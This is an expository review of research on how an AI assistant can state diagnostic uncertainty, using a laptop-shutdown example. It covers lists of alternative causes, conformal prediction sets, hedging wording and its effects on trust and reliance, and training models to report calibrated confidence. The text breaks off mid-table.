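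Patients seem to respond better to a list of possibilities than to a doctor who only admits to being unsure. Bhise and colleagues (2018) had 71 people read about a doctor who was uncertain about a diagnosis. Those who read that the doctor was "not sure" rated the doctor as less competent, and reported less trust and less willingness to follow the advice, than those who read a list of possible diagnoses or a "most likely" one. These ratings don't show whether readers understood how uncertain the diagnosis was, and a list would be no improvement if it made the doctor seem competent by hiding the doubt.

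### How many rivals to list

Coverage is how often a list contains a right answer. For the laptop, coverage rises from 35% with the battery alone to 85% with all four named causes. Each added cause helps fewer owners than the one before.

Mentioning even one alternative may make people less fixed on the best guess. Hirt and Markman (1995) proposed in *Multiple Explanation* that considering any plausible alternative, not only the opposite outcome, leads people to think of several possibilities and judge with less bias. By that reasoning, mentioning overheating might prompt the owner to think of other causes too.

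#### Reading several answers from one model

In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) tested how people respond when a model's answers disagree. They asked 252 people which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Participants gave their own answer, read one to three passages from an AI assistant, and then answered three questions about the content. Each passage was up to 180 words and named either the United Kingdom, the correct answer, or Germany.

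When passages disagreed, people rated the AI as less capable but understood the information better. Both effects were small, at 0.16 and 0.13 standard deviations (a standard deviation is roughly how far a typical score lies from the average). The gain in understanding appeared only after the researchers adjusted for factors such as how many passages were right and which came first. Without that adjustment, average comprehension scores were about the same.

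Disagreement between passages improved understanding among people who read two passages but had no significant effect among those who read three. One participant wrote that the differences "forced me to stop and consider the information". Many people who read three passages went with the majority, and Lee and colleagues suspect that the extra reading also made some of them skim.

Disagreement also made people less likely to give up their own answer. These are the results for people whose first answer differed from the AI's answer, or from the majority answer when passages conflicted:

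| What they read | Changed to the AI's answer |
|---|---|
| One passage, or several that agreed | 54 of 57 (95%) |
| Three passages, two against one | 38 of 54 (70%) |

Among those who had been right to begin with, 18 of 19 gave up the right answer when every passage was wrong, and 11 of 16 did when one of the three passages supported it. Including the right answer, even in the minority, therefore seems to help a little, though these groups are small.

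Lee and colleagues recommend showing one answer when a model is right more than about 90% of the time, and two when it is less accurate. They simulated accuracies from 50% to 98%, so their analysis doesn't cover a guess with a 35% chance of being right. No one in the experiment saw three different answers either, because the third passage always repeated one of the two countries. The results are a good reason not to show an owner three full replies, but they don't give much reason to leave faulty memory off a short list.

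A later study, *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (2025), found that showing several responses had no statistically significant effect on how trustworthy, reliable or humanlike people found the system. Users checked the responses against one another, and some took disagreement as a sign that the model knew more. The evidence for improved understanding still comes mainly from a single question about Nobel laureates.

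#### What users say about comparing answers

Without help, people tend to compare only a few of a model's answers. *RELIC* (Cheng, Sachan and colleagues, 2024) first observed five people checking a model's answers by generating more of them. All five stopped at five or fewer answers per question. One said that even with ten, they would pick three at random to inspect. Another found it slow to go back and forth between answers and remember what each contained.

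The RELIC tool makes the comparison easier. It shows one main reply, marks how many other samples support or contradict each claim, and lets the user open the alternatives. In a test, all ten participants said they would never ask an ordinary chatbot the same question several times to compare its replies. With RELIC, they were more willing to look at the other samples.

The participants disagreed about how to read the counts. Some removed any claim that most samples left out, while others kept a minor detail if no sample contradicted it. Several broadened a doubtful claim instead of deleting it. Two changed a birthplace from "Leominster, Massachusetts" to "Massachusetts" because the samples named different towns in that state. An owner could similarly settle for "a power or heat problem" after seeing both the battery and overheating on a list.

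Ten people are too few to show how most users would behave, but the complaints from both groups suggest that the software should do the comparing. The owner should see one list of distinct causes instead of 20 replies to sort through.

### Lists with a chosen hit rate

A fixed number of rivals is too long for some questions and too short for others. Conformal prediction varies the length so that, over many questions, the lists contain the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 90%. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, describe a standard version. For laptops, it might work like this:

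1. Collect past repairs with confirmed causes, separate from the model's training data. Suppose there are 99.
2. Give each repair a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true cause. If the model gave the battery 35% and the battery was at fault, the score is 0.65.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and find the one at position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up. Here *n* is the number of repairs and *α* is the acceptable error rate, so the position is 100 × 0.9, or 90. Suppose the 90th score is 0.87.
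4. For a new laptop, list every cause with a score below 0.87, which means a probability above 13%.

The guarantee depends on the new laptop being a case like the old ones. If it is, the score of its true cause is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 when added to the 99 old scores. The true cause makes the list if its score ranks from 1 to 90, which has a 90% chance of happening.

For the laptop in the example, the list would contain the battery, overheating, faulty memory and "something else". If the model had given the battery 95%, the list would contain only the battery. A longer list therefore shows the reader that the model is less certain.

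The method doesn't need accurate probabilities, although poor ones tend to produce longer lists. It assumes that the new cases are exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that shuffling them together wouldn't change the statistics. A new line of laptops with defective batteries would violate this assumption. So would records from repair shops, if most owners fix simple faults at home.

The 90% is also an average over all questions. If 80 of 100 questions are easy and 20 are hard, lists that contain the right answer for 95% of the easy ones and 70% of the hard ones reach 90% overall. A developer can't promise a 90% chance to an owner whose laptop is one of the hard cases.

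The four named causes cover only 85% of the laptops in the example, so a list can reach 90% only by including "something else", which nobody can test for. Any assistant that has to generate the possible answers itself has the same problem, because no threshold can add a cause that the model didn't generate.

### How people decide with such lists

Cresswell and colleagues gave each of 450 people one of three tasks: recognizing an object shown for 0.22 seconds, labeling the emotion in an online comment, or classifying a name in a sentence. Each person got no help, the model's top three answers, or a conformal list. The two kinds of list contained the right answer about equally often, and neither showed probabilities or the model's ranking.

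In all three tasks, people given conformal lists were more accurate than people given three answers. This is probably because the conformal lists were shorter, averaging 1.7 to 2.5 answers, and their length showed how certain the model was. The lists helped most when they contained a single answer. They didn't consistently save time, since reading a list takes effort.

A follow-up experiment lengthened the lists for the emotion task:

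| Help with the emotion task | Average answers on the list | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Top three answers | 3 | 55.4% |
| Longer conformal lists | 2.77 | 56.9% |
| Original conformal lists | 2.49 | 59.1% |

The model's best guess alone was right 67.2% of the time, higher than the accuracy in any row. In the task with names, the model alone also did better than people with its help. If a person has nothing to add, a list gives them a chance to replace a good answer with a worse one. A laptop owner is better placed because they can pick a cause from the list and test it.

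#### Smaller lists and forced choices

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, collected 194,407 answers from 2,751 people who sorted images into 16 categories. Unless the images were very easy, people did better with shorter lists of suggested categories. A strict version, which made people choose from the list, produced more right answers than one that added an "Other" option, across the range of settings that the researchers considered competitive.

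Even so, a "something else" entry may help laptop owners. An "Other" option hurts accuracy when people choose it although the right answer is on the list, but it helps when the right answer is missing. In 15 of 100 laptops, the cause is not one of the four named, and no rule can guarantee that it will be.

Forcing people to choose from a list can also harm some of them, even if it helps on average. In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) define harm as someone failing because of the list when they would have succeeded alone. Their method limits how often this happens but somewhat reduces average accuracy.

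#### Hard and unfamiliar cases

*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024) tested much longer lists. About 600 people labeled 16 images each, choosing from 1,000 possible labels. They worked either without help or with the model's top answer, its top ten answers, or a conformal list. Overall accuracy was 41% without help, 63% with one answer, 64% with ten, and 66% with a conformal list, so the choice of display made little difference on average.

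It mattered more for particular kinds of images. Some were distorted, for example with blur or snow, so that they no longer resembled the images used to set the length of the lists:

| Images | No help | Top answer | Top ten | Conformal list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, undistorted (about 8 labels on the conformal list) | – | 56% | 65% | 74% |
| Easy, distorted | – | 90% | 86% | 80% |
| Hard, distorted (about 30 labels) | 24% | 17% | 36% | 45% |
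| Hard, distorted (about 91 labels) | 52% | 41% | 30% | 51% |

On easy distorted images, the extra labels hindered people. On hard distorted images, the conformal lists included the right answer far more often than the top-ten lists did, but with 91 labels people did no better than with no help. On hard undistorted images, accuracy with conformal lists fell from 74% to 53% when the lists grew from about 8 labels to about 51.

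Long lists fail partly because people miss the right answer even when it is listed. About 60% of the mistakes people made on undistorted images with conformal lists happened when the right label was on the list. A laptop owner shown 50 possible faults would probably have the same difficulty.

In these experiments, people chose a label, which is simpler than deciding what to test or buy. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that researchers lack a deep understanding of how people use such lists, and that the field has put coverage ahead of other goals, such as reducing the cost of the resulting decisions. A list that contains the right cause 90% of the time can be less useful than a shorter one that leads more owners to a cheap repair.

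For the laptop, three named causes and a remainder seem about right. The power circuit is a real possibility, but the owner can't test it at home, and the advice would be to take the laptop to a repair shop, as with any unlisted cause. Moving it into the remainder shortens the list without removing anything the owner could act on.

### Order and probabilities

The most probable cause should normally come first, because readers give early answers extra weight. Lee and colleagues found that people were less likely to identify the right country when the first passage named the wrong one. In the image-labeling study, half of the people who said they trusted the conformal lists said they focused on the top suggestions.

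A ranking alone doesn't show how much more likely the first answer is than the others. Battery, overheating and memory would appear in the same order at 35%, 25% and 15% as at 90%, 5% and 1%. An owner could buy a battery with some confidence at 90% but should test first at 35%.

The best order for checking the causes can also differ from their order of probability, since some checks are much quicker than others. If the assistant mixes the two orders, an owner who sees the five-minute heat check at the top of the list may think overheating is the most likely cause. The assistant is clearer when it ranks the causes by probability and says separately what to do first.

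Probabilities show how far apart the alternatives are, provided that they are reasonably accurate. In the image-labeling study, the lists of ten included the model's probabilities and the conformal lists didn't. The researchers suggest that this may be one reason why the lists of ten did better on easy distorted images. On hard distorted images, the model's probabilities were unreliable and the lists of ten often lacked the right label. An assistant that can't estimate probabilities could still write "the battery is slightly more likely than overheating", which ranks the two causes and shows roughly how far apart they are.

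Percentages are more convenient in a list than fractions. "About one in three" works well for a single cause, but comparing one in three, one in four and one in seven takes some arithmetic. Rounding to the nearest 5% keeps the figures easy to compare.

### Stating the remainder

People tend to underestimate the probability of causes that a list doesn't name. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed this in 1978 by asking people why a car might fail to start. One group saw a full list of causes, such as battery and fuel problems, and gave "all other problems" a probability of about 8%. Another group saw the list with several causes removed. To match the first group's estimates, their figure for "all other problems" should have been about 47%, but it was only about 14%.

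Doctors make the same mistake. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) gave doctors the case of a woman with abdominal pain. Some estimated the chances of two named conditions and "none of the above", and they gave "none of the above" 50% on average. Others saw a list that also named three more conditions. The chances they gave to those three and "none of the above" added up to 69%, although together these covered the same possibilities as "none of the above" on the shorter list.

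Tversky and Koehler explain such results in *Support Theory* (1994). According to the theory, people judge descriptions of events, and two descriptions of the same event can seem unequally likely. Each description has some support, meaning the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability of A rather than B is

*s*(A) / (*s*(A) + *s*(B))

where *s* is support. Naming the parts of a category, which the theory calls unpacking, tends to increase its support, because it reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked or makes them more vivid. In one experiment, people put the chance that a death in the United States was from natural causes at 58%. Others judged cancer, heart attack and other natural causes separately, and their answers added up to 73%.

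For the laptop, suppose "a worn battery" has support of 35, while "some other fault" has only 45 because few causes come to mind. The owner would then put the chance of a worn battery at 35/80, or 44%. Naming overheating, memory and the other possibilities might raise their combined support to 65, which would lower the estimate to 35/100, or 35%.

The theory also shows how a reply could mislead without saying anything false. If it described a battery that "has lost capacity, has a dead cell or no longer holds a charge" but listed everything else only as "some other fault", the support for the battery might rise to 45. The owner would then put the chance of a battery fault at 45/90, or 50%. A fair list therefore describes the best guess and the alternatives in about the same detail.

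For the remainder, this means giving a number and an example. "25% something else, such as a fault in the power circuit" is harder to overlook than "or something else". Counts may also help, since Tversky and Koehler found the distortion was smaller when people judged frequencies than when they judged probabilities. The assistant shouldn't list many examples, though, because that could make the remainder seem too likely.

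### How dividing the rivals affects the leader

The size of the strongest rival also affects how likely the leader seems. Windschitl and Wells (1998), in *The Alternative-Outcomes Effect*, had some people in their raffle experiment rate their chance of winning in words and others as a number:

| Other players' tickets | Feeling of certainty, in words (0–10) | Estimate as a number |
|---|---|---|
| 14, 13, 15, 12, 13 | 6.1 | About 33% |
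| 52, 6, 2, 2, 5 | 5.3 | About 31% |

The true chance was 24% in both cases. People's numerical estimates hardly differed, so they seem to have understood the odds, but their answers did differ when they chose from a scale of words running from "impossible" to "certain". In further studies, how the rivals were divided also affected how concerned people felt and what they chose to do.

Windschitl and Wells conclude that people intuitively compare the leading possibility with its strongest rival rather than with all its rivals combined. Three experiments in *The influence of alternative outcomes on gut-level perceptions of certainty* (2001) replicated the effect with other ways of dividing the raffle tickets.

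This kind of comparison already makes the battery look more likely than it is. Splitting overheating into a blocked vent (10%), a failing fan (8%) and dried-out thermal paste (7%) would make its lead look even larger, because the next most likely cause listed would be faulty memory at 15% instead of overheating at 25%. The battery's chance would still be 35%.

Adding very unlikely causes can have a similar effect. Windschitl and Chambers (2004) found that implausible alternatives, which they called duds, often made the leading possibility seem more likely. A list that ends with a virus and a stuck power button, at 1% each, might therefore strengthen the owner's belief that the battery is at fault while looking more thorough.

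Naming causes that the owner hadn't considered should lower the owner's estimate of the chance that it's the battery, but dividing those causes finely can make the battery feel more certain. The assistant can limit this effect by grouping causes that need the same repair, leaving out implausible ones, and stating the total, as in "There's about a 65% chance that it isn't the battery." The total may not remove the effect completely, because people's feelings can differ from numbers they understand.

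### What would tell the rivals apart

A list becomes more useful when each cause comes with a clue that the owner can look for. A good clue is common with one cause and uncommon with the others. Suppose 70% of overheating laptops shut down mainly during games or video calls, compared with 20% of laptops with worn batteries. The odds of battery to overheating start at 35 to 25. If the owner has noticed this pattern, they become

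(35 × 0.20) : (25 × 0.70) = 7 : 17.5

so overheating is now two and a half times as likely as the battery. The laptop's age would be a poor clue for choosing between these two, because both batteries and cooling systems deteriorate over time.

Clues also let owners use what they already know. A laptop owner may have noticed a loud fan, or that the laptop tends to shut down when unplugged, but may not have thought it worth mentioning. In the experiments with images, by contrast, people could only look again at the same picture.

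### When a list does more harm than good

Each extra cause makes the reply longer and draws attention away from the others. Reading one more line takes almost no time, but following it up may take much longer. If a cause has a 1% chance of being the right one and takes an hour to check, 99 of every 100 owners who check it will spend that hour and find nothing. The assistant should leave such a cause out unless missing it would be dangerous.

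Kirchhof and colleagues found that asking a model for alternatives can also lead it to invent them. If a user asks for the capital of France, "Paris, or possibly Lyon" is a worse answer than "Paris". Requiring three causes in every reply would encourage such padding, so the instruction should set a maximum and allow a single answer.

Even plausible alternatives aren't always worth listing. If they all lead to the same action, the reply can go straight to the advice. For example, someone whose laptop is under warranty might only need to know that the manufacturer will diagnose it for free. A user in a hurry may want only the best guess and its probability, with the other causes available on request.

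### A list for the laptop

For the owner who has described only random shutdowns, the assistant could write:

> I roughly estimate a 35% chance that the cause is a worn battery, which makes it the most likely single cause, but there's about a 65% chance that it's something else. A worn battery usually makes the laptop shut down when it's unplugged. Overheating (about 25%) makes the laptop hot or the fan loud, often during games or video calls. Faulty memory (about 15%) also causes freezes or error screens, whether or not the laptop is plugged in. The remaining 25% or so covers other causes, such as a fault in the power circuit, which a repair shop would need to check. I'd start by looking at the case. If it's bulging, the laptop needs to be turned off and not charged, because a swollen battery can catch fire. Otherwise, I suggest backing up your files and checking for heat before you buy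 anything. Does it shut down only when it's unplugged?

This is around 130 words, shorter than one of the longer passages in the Nobel laureate experiment. It mentions the swollen battery in the instructions, where a cause with a 1% chance can get attention without seeming like one of the most likely causes.

The list should change when the owner answers. If the laptop does shut down only when unplugged, faulty memory becomes so unlikely (7%) that it no longer needs its own line:

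> That makes a worn battery much more likely, at about 70%. I'd test it before buying a new one. If it passes, I'd check for overheating next (about 10%). There's also about a 20% chance that it's something else, which a repair shop could look into.

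## How stated doubt changes trust and reliance

When an assistant says the battery is its best guess but probably not the fault, the owner might trust the assistant less, ignore the guess, or make better use of it. Experiments distinguish these outcomes by measuring trust, agreement and accuracy. Trust is what people think of the speaker and whether they want its advice again. Agreement is how often people's final answers match the advice, and accuracy is how often their final answers are right. An owner could admire the assistant's honesty and still order a new battery without testing the old one.

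### "I'm not sure" and "It's not clear"

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 people in the US eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants also saw answers from "AI System A", a fictional search assistant whose answers came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. Four of its eight answers were wrong. Participants could open the links in its answers or search the web before giving their own.

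One group saw no AI answers, and another saw plain answers that began with "Yes" or "No". For the other two groups, half of the answers began with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems like") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems like"). The researchers chose which answers to hedge at random, so a hedge did not indicate whether the answer was right.

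| | No AI | Plain answers | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI's answer | 58% | 81% | 75% | 78% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | – | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 |
| Belief that the system is trustworthy (1–5) | – | 3.90 | 3.86 | 4.00 |
| Wish to use the system (1–5) | – | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |
| Final answer was right | 74% | 64% | 73% | 68% |

The 58% in the first column is how often people gave the same answer as the AI without having seen it. Compared with plain answers, first-person hedges significantly reduced agreement, confidence and the wish to use the system, and raised accuracy by 9 points. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects on agreement, confidence and accuracy, and these effects could be due to chance. Neither kind changed how trustworthy people thought the system was.

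The gain in accuracy came from the questions the AI got wrong. These are the shares of participants who answered correctly:

| Replies | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Group with plain answers only | 89% | 33% |
| First-person group, reply without a hedge | 92% | 44% |
| First-person group, reply with a hedge | 89% | 52% |
| Impersonal group, reply without a hedge | 95% | 33% |
| Impersonal group, reply with a hedge | 83% | 48% |

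People in the first-person group did better on wrong answers even when the reply had no hedge (44% against 33%). In the impersonal group, people did better only when the reply was hedged. First-person hedges may make people warier of the whole assistant, while impersonal ones affect only the reply that contains them. This breakdown was exploratory, but participants' explanations fit it. About 21% of the first-person group attributed the hedges to limitations of the AI, compared with 7% of the impersonal group. The impersonal group more often blamed a hard question or conflicting information.

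First-person hedges also led people to check answers more often. Participants reported doing their own web search for 34% of hedged replies and 23% of the others. The equivalent for a laptop owner would be testing the battery before buying a new one.

Unlike the laptop case, the experiment used questions with only two possible answers, so someone who doubted a "yes" had a reason to answer "no". A laptop owner who doubts that the battery is at fault still doesn't know which other part to suspect.

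### Hedging the right replies

Random hedges can only make people more careful in general. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested hedges aimed at mistakes. They showed 210 people recorded exchanges in which a person described a puzzle piece and GPT-4.1 picked one from a set of 24. The model picked the right piece about 36% of the time, which made it about as reliable as the battery guess. Participants could accept the choice, undo it, ask for an explanation or give a clearer instruction.

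| What participants saw | Accepted right choices | Accepted wrong choices |
|---|---|---|
| The model's original message | 79% | 78% |
| The message and a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| The same, with hedges on wrong choices only | 74% | 36% |
| The same, with hedges based on the model's uncertainty | 60% | 50% |
| The original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

With the original message, people accepted right and wrong choices equally often. A precise description didn't make the model sound less confident, but it helped because people could compare it with the instruction. Similarly, describing the signs of a worn battery would let a laptop's owner compare them with what the laptop does.

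When researchers used the answer key to place hedges, the hedges reduced acceptance of wrong choices almost as much as seeing the board did, but no real assistant could place hedges this way. In another version, software added a hedge when the model spread its stated probabilities widely over the pieces. About 69% of the hedged choices were wrong, barely more than the 64% of all choices that were wrong. When this method hedged a right choice, only 49% of people accepted it, compared with 87% of those who saw the same choice without a hedge. None of the differences between this version and the description alone were statistically significant, so the model's own hedges brought no clear benefit.

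Poelitz and colleagues count a hedge on a right choice as a false alarm. That standard is too strict, because an answer with a 35% chance of being right deserves a hedge even when it turns out to be right. A more useful test is whether hedged answers are right much less often than unhedged ones, and here they weren't.

### Marking words, steps or the whole reply

An assistant can also show doubt about individual parts of a reply. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of them wrong. One group saw only the answers. Each of the others saw one of these displays:

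- a bar showing one uncertainty figure for the whole reply
- a diagram of the arguments for and against the answer, with a figure for each
- red shading on individual words, darker for words with a lower token probability

Shading the words increased agreement from 67% to 73%. The increase was about 6 points for both right and wrong answers, so it didn't reflect better judgment. Perhaps the unshaded words looked verified. But token probabilities measure how likely the model is to choose a word, not whether the sentence is true.

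The diagram didn't change agreement, but people who saw it checked less. They opened links for 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group that saw only the answers, and searched the web for 25%, compared with 34%. They searched more often when the AI was wrong (34%) than when it was right (16%), so some of the searches they skipped may have been unnecessary.

Accuracy was between 62% and 66% in every group, with no significant differences. The bar and the diagram both lowered people's confidence in their own answers, which is of little use if those answers don't improve. The displays also differed in appearance and in how the software calculated the figures, so the amount of detail may not explain all of these effects.

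For the laptop, a list with a percentage beside each cause looks more like the diagram than like the shaded words. An owner could take it to mean that the assistant has already checked the causes, which is another reason to tell them to test the battery.

### Unsure advisers and uncertain advice

People often take confidence as a sign of knowledge, and in several experiments they preferred overconfident human advisers to well-calibrated ones. Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, asked whether people dislike the uncertainty itself or only an adviser who seems unsure. In 11 studies, 4,806 participants received advice about an uncertain event, then rated the advice or chose between two advisers.

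People rated advisers who said they were "not sure" below confident ones. But they didn't mark down advisers who gave a range of outcomes, stated a probability, or said that one event was "more likely" than another. When they had to choose, they more often picked the adviser with uncertain advice than the one with certain advice. In one exception, mentioned in Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, people disliked a "probably" from an adviser who otherwise sounded confident.

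These results suggest that "The battery is the most likely single cause, at about one in three" would reduce trust in the assistant only a little. "I'm not sure, but it might be the battery" would probably reduce it more, because it draws attention to the assistant's lack of confidence. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, too, only first-person hedges made people less willing to use the system. The title of a 2024 psychology paper, *"I am certain" is less credible than "It is certain"*, reports a similar effect for claims of certainty. In both cases, "I" may make listeners think about the speaker's state of mind instead of the facts.

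But wording that protects trust may warn people less effectively. The first-person hedges that lowered people's trust in the system were also the ones that clearly improved their answers.

#### Ranges around a best guess

In 12 later studies, Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*, measured whether people follow uncertain advice, not only whether they like it. The 17,615 participants made predictions, mostly about sports, and then saw another forecast. For an American football game, this might be a best guess of 45 total points, with or without a stated 75% chance that the total would fall between 30 and 60.

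In all but one of the studies, people were more likely to follow the forecast when it came with a range, though not every difference was statistically significant. The effect didn't depend on the quality of the advice, so the range made advice more persuasive without helping people reject bad forecasts. One possible reason is that people give up their own estimate when it falls outside the range. That can't happen with a diagnosis, which has no range of numbers. A range with a 75% chance of being right is also much more reassuring than a diagnosis with a 35% chance.

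van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, separated trust in a figure from trust in its source. In their first experiment, 1,122 people read about UK unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Everyone saw an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Some also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000), and others read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

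| Average rating | Estimate only | With a range | With a verbal statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | 4.14 | 4.78 | 5.82 |
| Trust in the number | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| Trust in the writers of the report | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

The verbal statement reduced trust in the number much more than the range did. It also slightly reduced trust in the writers, but a second experiment didn't replicate that result. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up with 10,519 people, found that a range around COVID-19 figures may slightly reduce trust in the number but doesn't affect trust in the source.

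These results support giving the owner a number, but the unemployment range extends only about 5% either side of the estimate, so readers could trust that estimate and be nearly right. An owner who fully trusts a 35% guess will be wrong most of the time, so some loss of trust in the guess is necessary. The aim is to avoid making the owner distrust the assistant as well.

### Ignoring the guess or accepting it anyway

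An owner who ignores the battery guess loses useful information. Testing one of the four named causes at random would find the fault about 21% of the time, compared with 35% for testing the battery first.

Some hedges make people disregard the answer that follows almost every time. In the trivia game by Zhou and colleagues, participants relied on answers introduced by "I'm not sure, maybe it's" only 4% of the time and on those introduced by "While there is some uncertainty, I would guess" 16% of the time. "I'm not sure" was also the most common hedge in the chat models' own answers. Not relying on a guess with a 35% chance of being right was reasonable in that game, because participants could look up the answer instead. But an owner who dismisses such a guess won't test the battery.

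Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, found that low numerical confidence led people to reject even accurate AI suggestions. People also found the system more useful when its stated confidence was high, which gives developers a commercial reason to overstate confidence.

The opposite failure is to read the hedge and buy the battery anyway, which wastes an average of $52 (65% of $80). One reason this could happen is that people start out trusting an AI system more than its own figures justify. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, studied this with 200 people who had to judge whether an AI's answers were right from its stated confidence. They modeled each person's judgments as

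log(*v*/(1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* × log(*c*/(1 − *c*))

where *c* is the confidence the AI states and *v* is the chance the person gives it of being right. The value *b* is general trust in the AI, and *w* is how strongly the person responds to its stated confidence. Someone who took every figure at face value would have *b* = 0 and *w* = 1. At the start, the averages were *b* = 0.60 and *w* = 0.69, so a typical participant would treat a stated 50% as about 65%.

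With the same values, a stated 35% becomes about 54%. An owner who reads the figure this way would think the battery is probably at fault, and 54% is above the 40% threshold for buying an $80 replacement. People differed widely and the task was artificial, so the 54% is only an illustration, but it shows how an owner can remember the number correctly and still act as if it were higher. This is another reason to also state the chance that the battery is fine.

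### After a confident answer turns out wrong

Li and Steyvers also found that people can learn to correct for misleading confidence. Their participants saw 50 answers, half of them right, and were told after each judgment whether it was correct. Some saw an overconfident AI whose answers were nearly always wrong at a stated confidence of 60%. Others saw an underconfident one whose answers were nearly always right at a stated confidence of 40%.

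| The AI's stated confidence | Correct judgments, first 10 answers | Correct judgments, last 10 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (lower when right) | 42% | 69% |

When the stated confidence was reversed, 44% of participants failed to learn the pattern, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups. The experiment made learning easy, because a person who used the stated confidence perfectly could have judged 97% of the answers correctly, while real assistants' confidence is much less informative.

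Discounting an overconfident assistant's answers is useful, but people may also start rejecting good ones. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023) reports that as few as five confidently wrong answers lowered trust over many later interactions. When the mistakes were all on one type of question, people lost trust in answers to that type. If an assistant confidently misdiagnoses a few laptops, people could therefore stop relying on its laptop diagnoses, even if it later becomes well calibrated.

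To learn how much to trust an assistant, people need to find out whether its answers were right. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss science and logic questions with an assistant that was always right, always wrong or right half the time. With feedback on the correct answers, people adopted the always-right assistant's answer 67% of the time and the always-wrong assistant's answer 21% of the time. Without feedback, the always-wrong assistant persuaded people 48% of the time and the always-right one 38%.

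In the first experiment, people held four conversations with feedback and then discussed a question they had been very unsure about. Even when the assistant had been wrong all four times, it persuaded 61% of people to accept its answer. These assistants were told to argue as persuasively as possible, so the results show how people respond to advocacy, not to a calibrated guess.

Research on human advisers may not fully apply to AI. In another of the experiments, with feedback, people accepted advice from language models 83% of the time and from other people 65% of the time. A hedge from an assistant may therefore need to offset more initial trust than the same hedge from a person.

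### When every reply has a hedge

If people learn what a hedge means from experience, an assistant can also teach them to ignore it. Suppose it answers 100 questions. Its answers to 80 of them have a 90% chance of being right, and the other 20 are weak guesses with a 35% chance, like the battery. What a hedge means then depends on which replies have one:

| Replies with a hedge | Hedged replies that are right | Other replies that are right |
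|---|---|---|
| The 20 weak guesses | 35% | 90% |
| The weak guesses and half of the strong answers | 72% | 90% |
| All 100 | 79% | – |

In the last row, a user who has tracked the results will expect a hedged answer to be right 79% of the time. When the assistant says "I'm not sure, but it might be the battery", that user has good reason to expect the battery to be at fault. The hedge is accurate, but the assistant has used it so often that it no longer helps the user tell which guesses are weak. A user who doesn't track results could make the mistake of doubting all 100 answers equally.

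Stating doubt as a number instead of a phrase helps only if the number varies between answers. An assistant that gives one answer a 35% chance of being right and another 90% shows users which is more reliable. Adding "about 70% sure" to every answer is as uninformative as always saying "I'm not sure". A general warning that AI can make mistakes has the same weakness, since it appears beside every answer.

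### What happens over months of use

The experiments on hedges and uncertainty displays in AI replies took around 20 to 25 minutes. A hedge may stand out in a set of eight questions but go unnoticed after hundreds of conversations. Or its effect could grow if users find that hedged answers are often wrong. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that people might behave differently with repeated use, or when the symptoms are their own. The 50 answers in Li and Steyvers's experiment took only about nine minutes and came with immediate feedback, which laptop owners rarely get.

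Research suggests that people's own judgments also change over several sessions with an AI. *The Confidence Equation*, in the Journal of Management Studies, describes six studies of corporate credit ratings. Over three sessions, people's initial estimates moved closer to the AI's suggestions and became more accurate. The same change could be harmful when the AI is wrong, because people who have learned to make similar judgments are less likely to notice its mistakes.

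*As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a decision-making experiment in which people's confidence in themselves moved towards the confidence an AI expressed. An assistant that hedges everything might therefore make a capable owner doubt what they already know about their laptop, while an overconfident one might make them too sure of themselves to test the battery.

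## Training a model to report several answers and testing the result

Developers can train a model to state how likely its answer is to be right, so that nobody has to extract the figure afterwards. In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained GPT-3 to give a single answer to each question, followed by a level such as "90% confidence" or "high confidence". These levels were well calibrated, and they stayed moderately so when the test questions differed from the training questions. The model also responded to its own uncertainty instead of imitating human examples.

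### Rewarding an honest figure

Right-or-wrong rewards give a model no reason to express doubt. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed this with a method called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model works out an answer, writes down what might be wrong with it, and states a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. It then earns

reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

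where *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score. If the answer's true chance of being right is *p*, the average reward is *p*² − (*q* − *p*)². For the laptop, that gives:

| Reply | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Battery, at 35% | 0.1225 |
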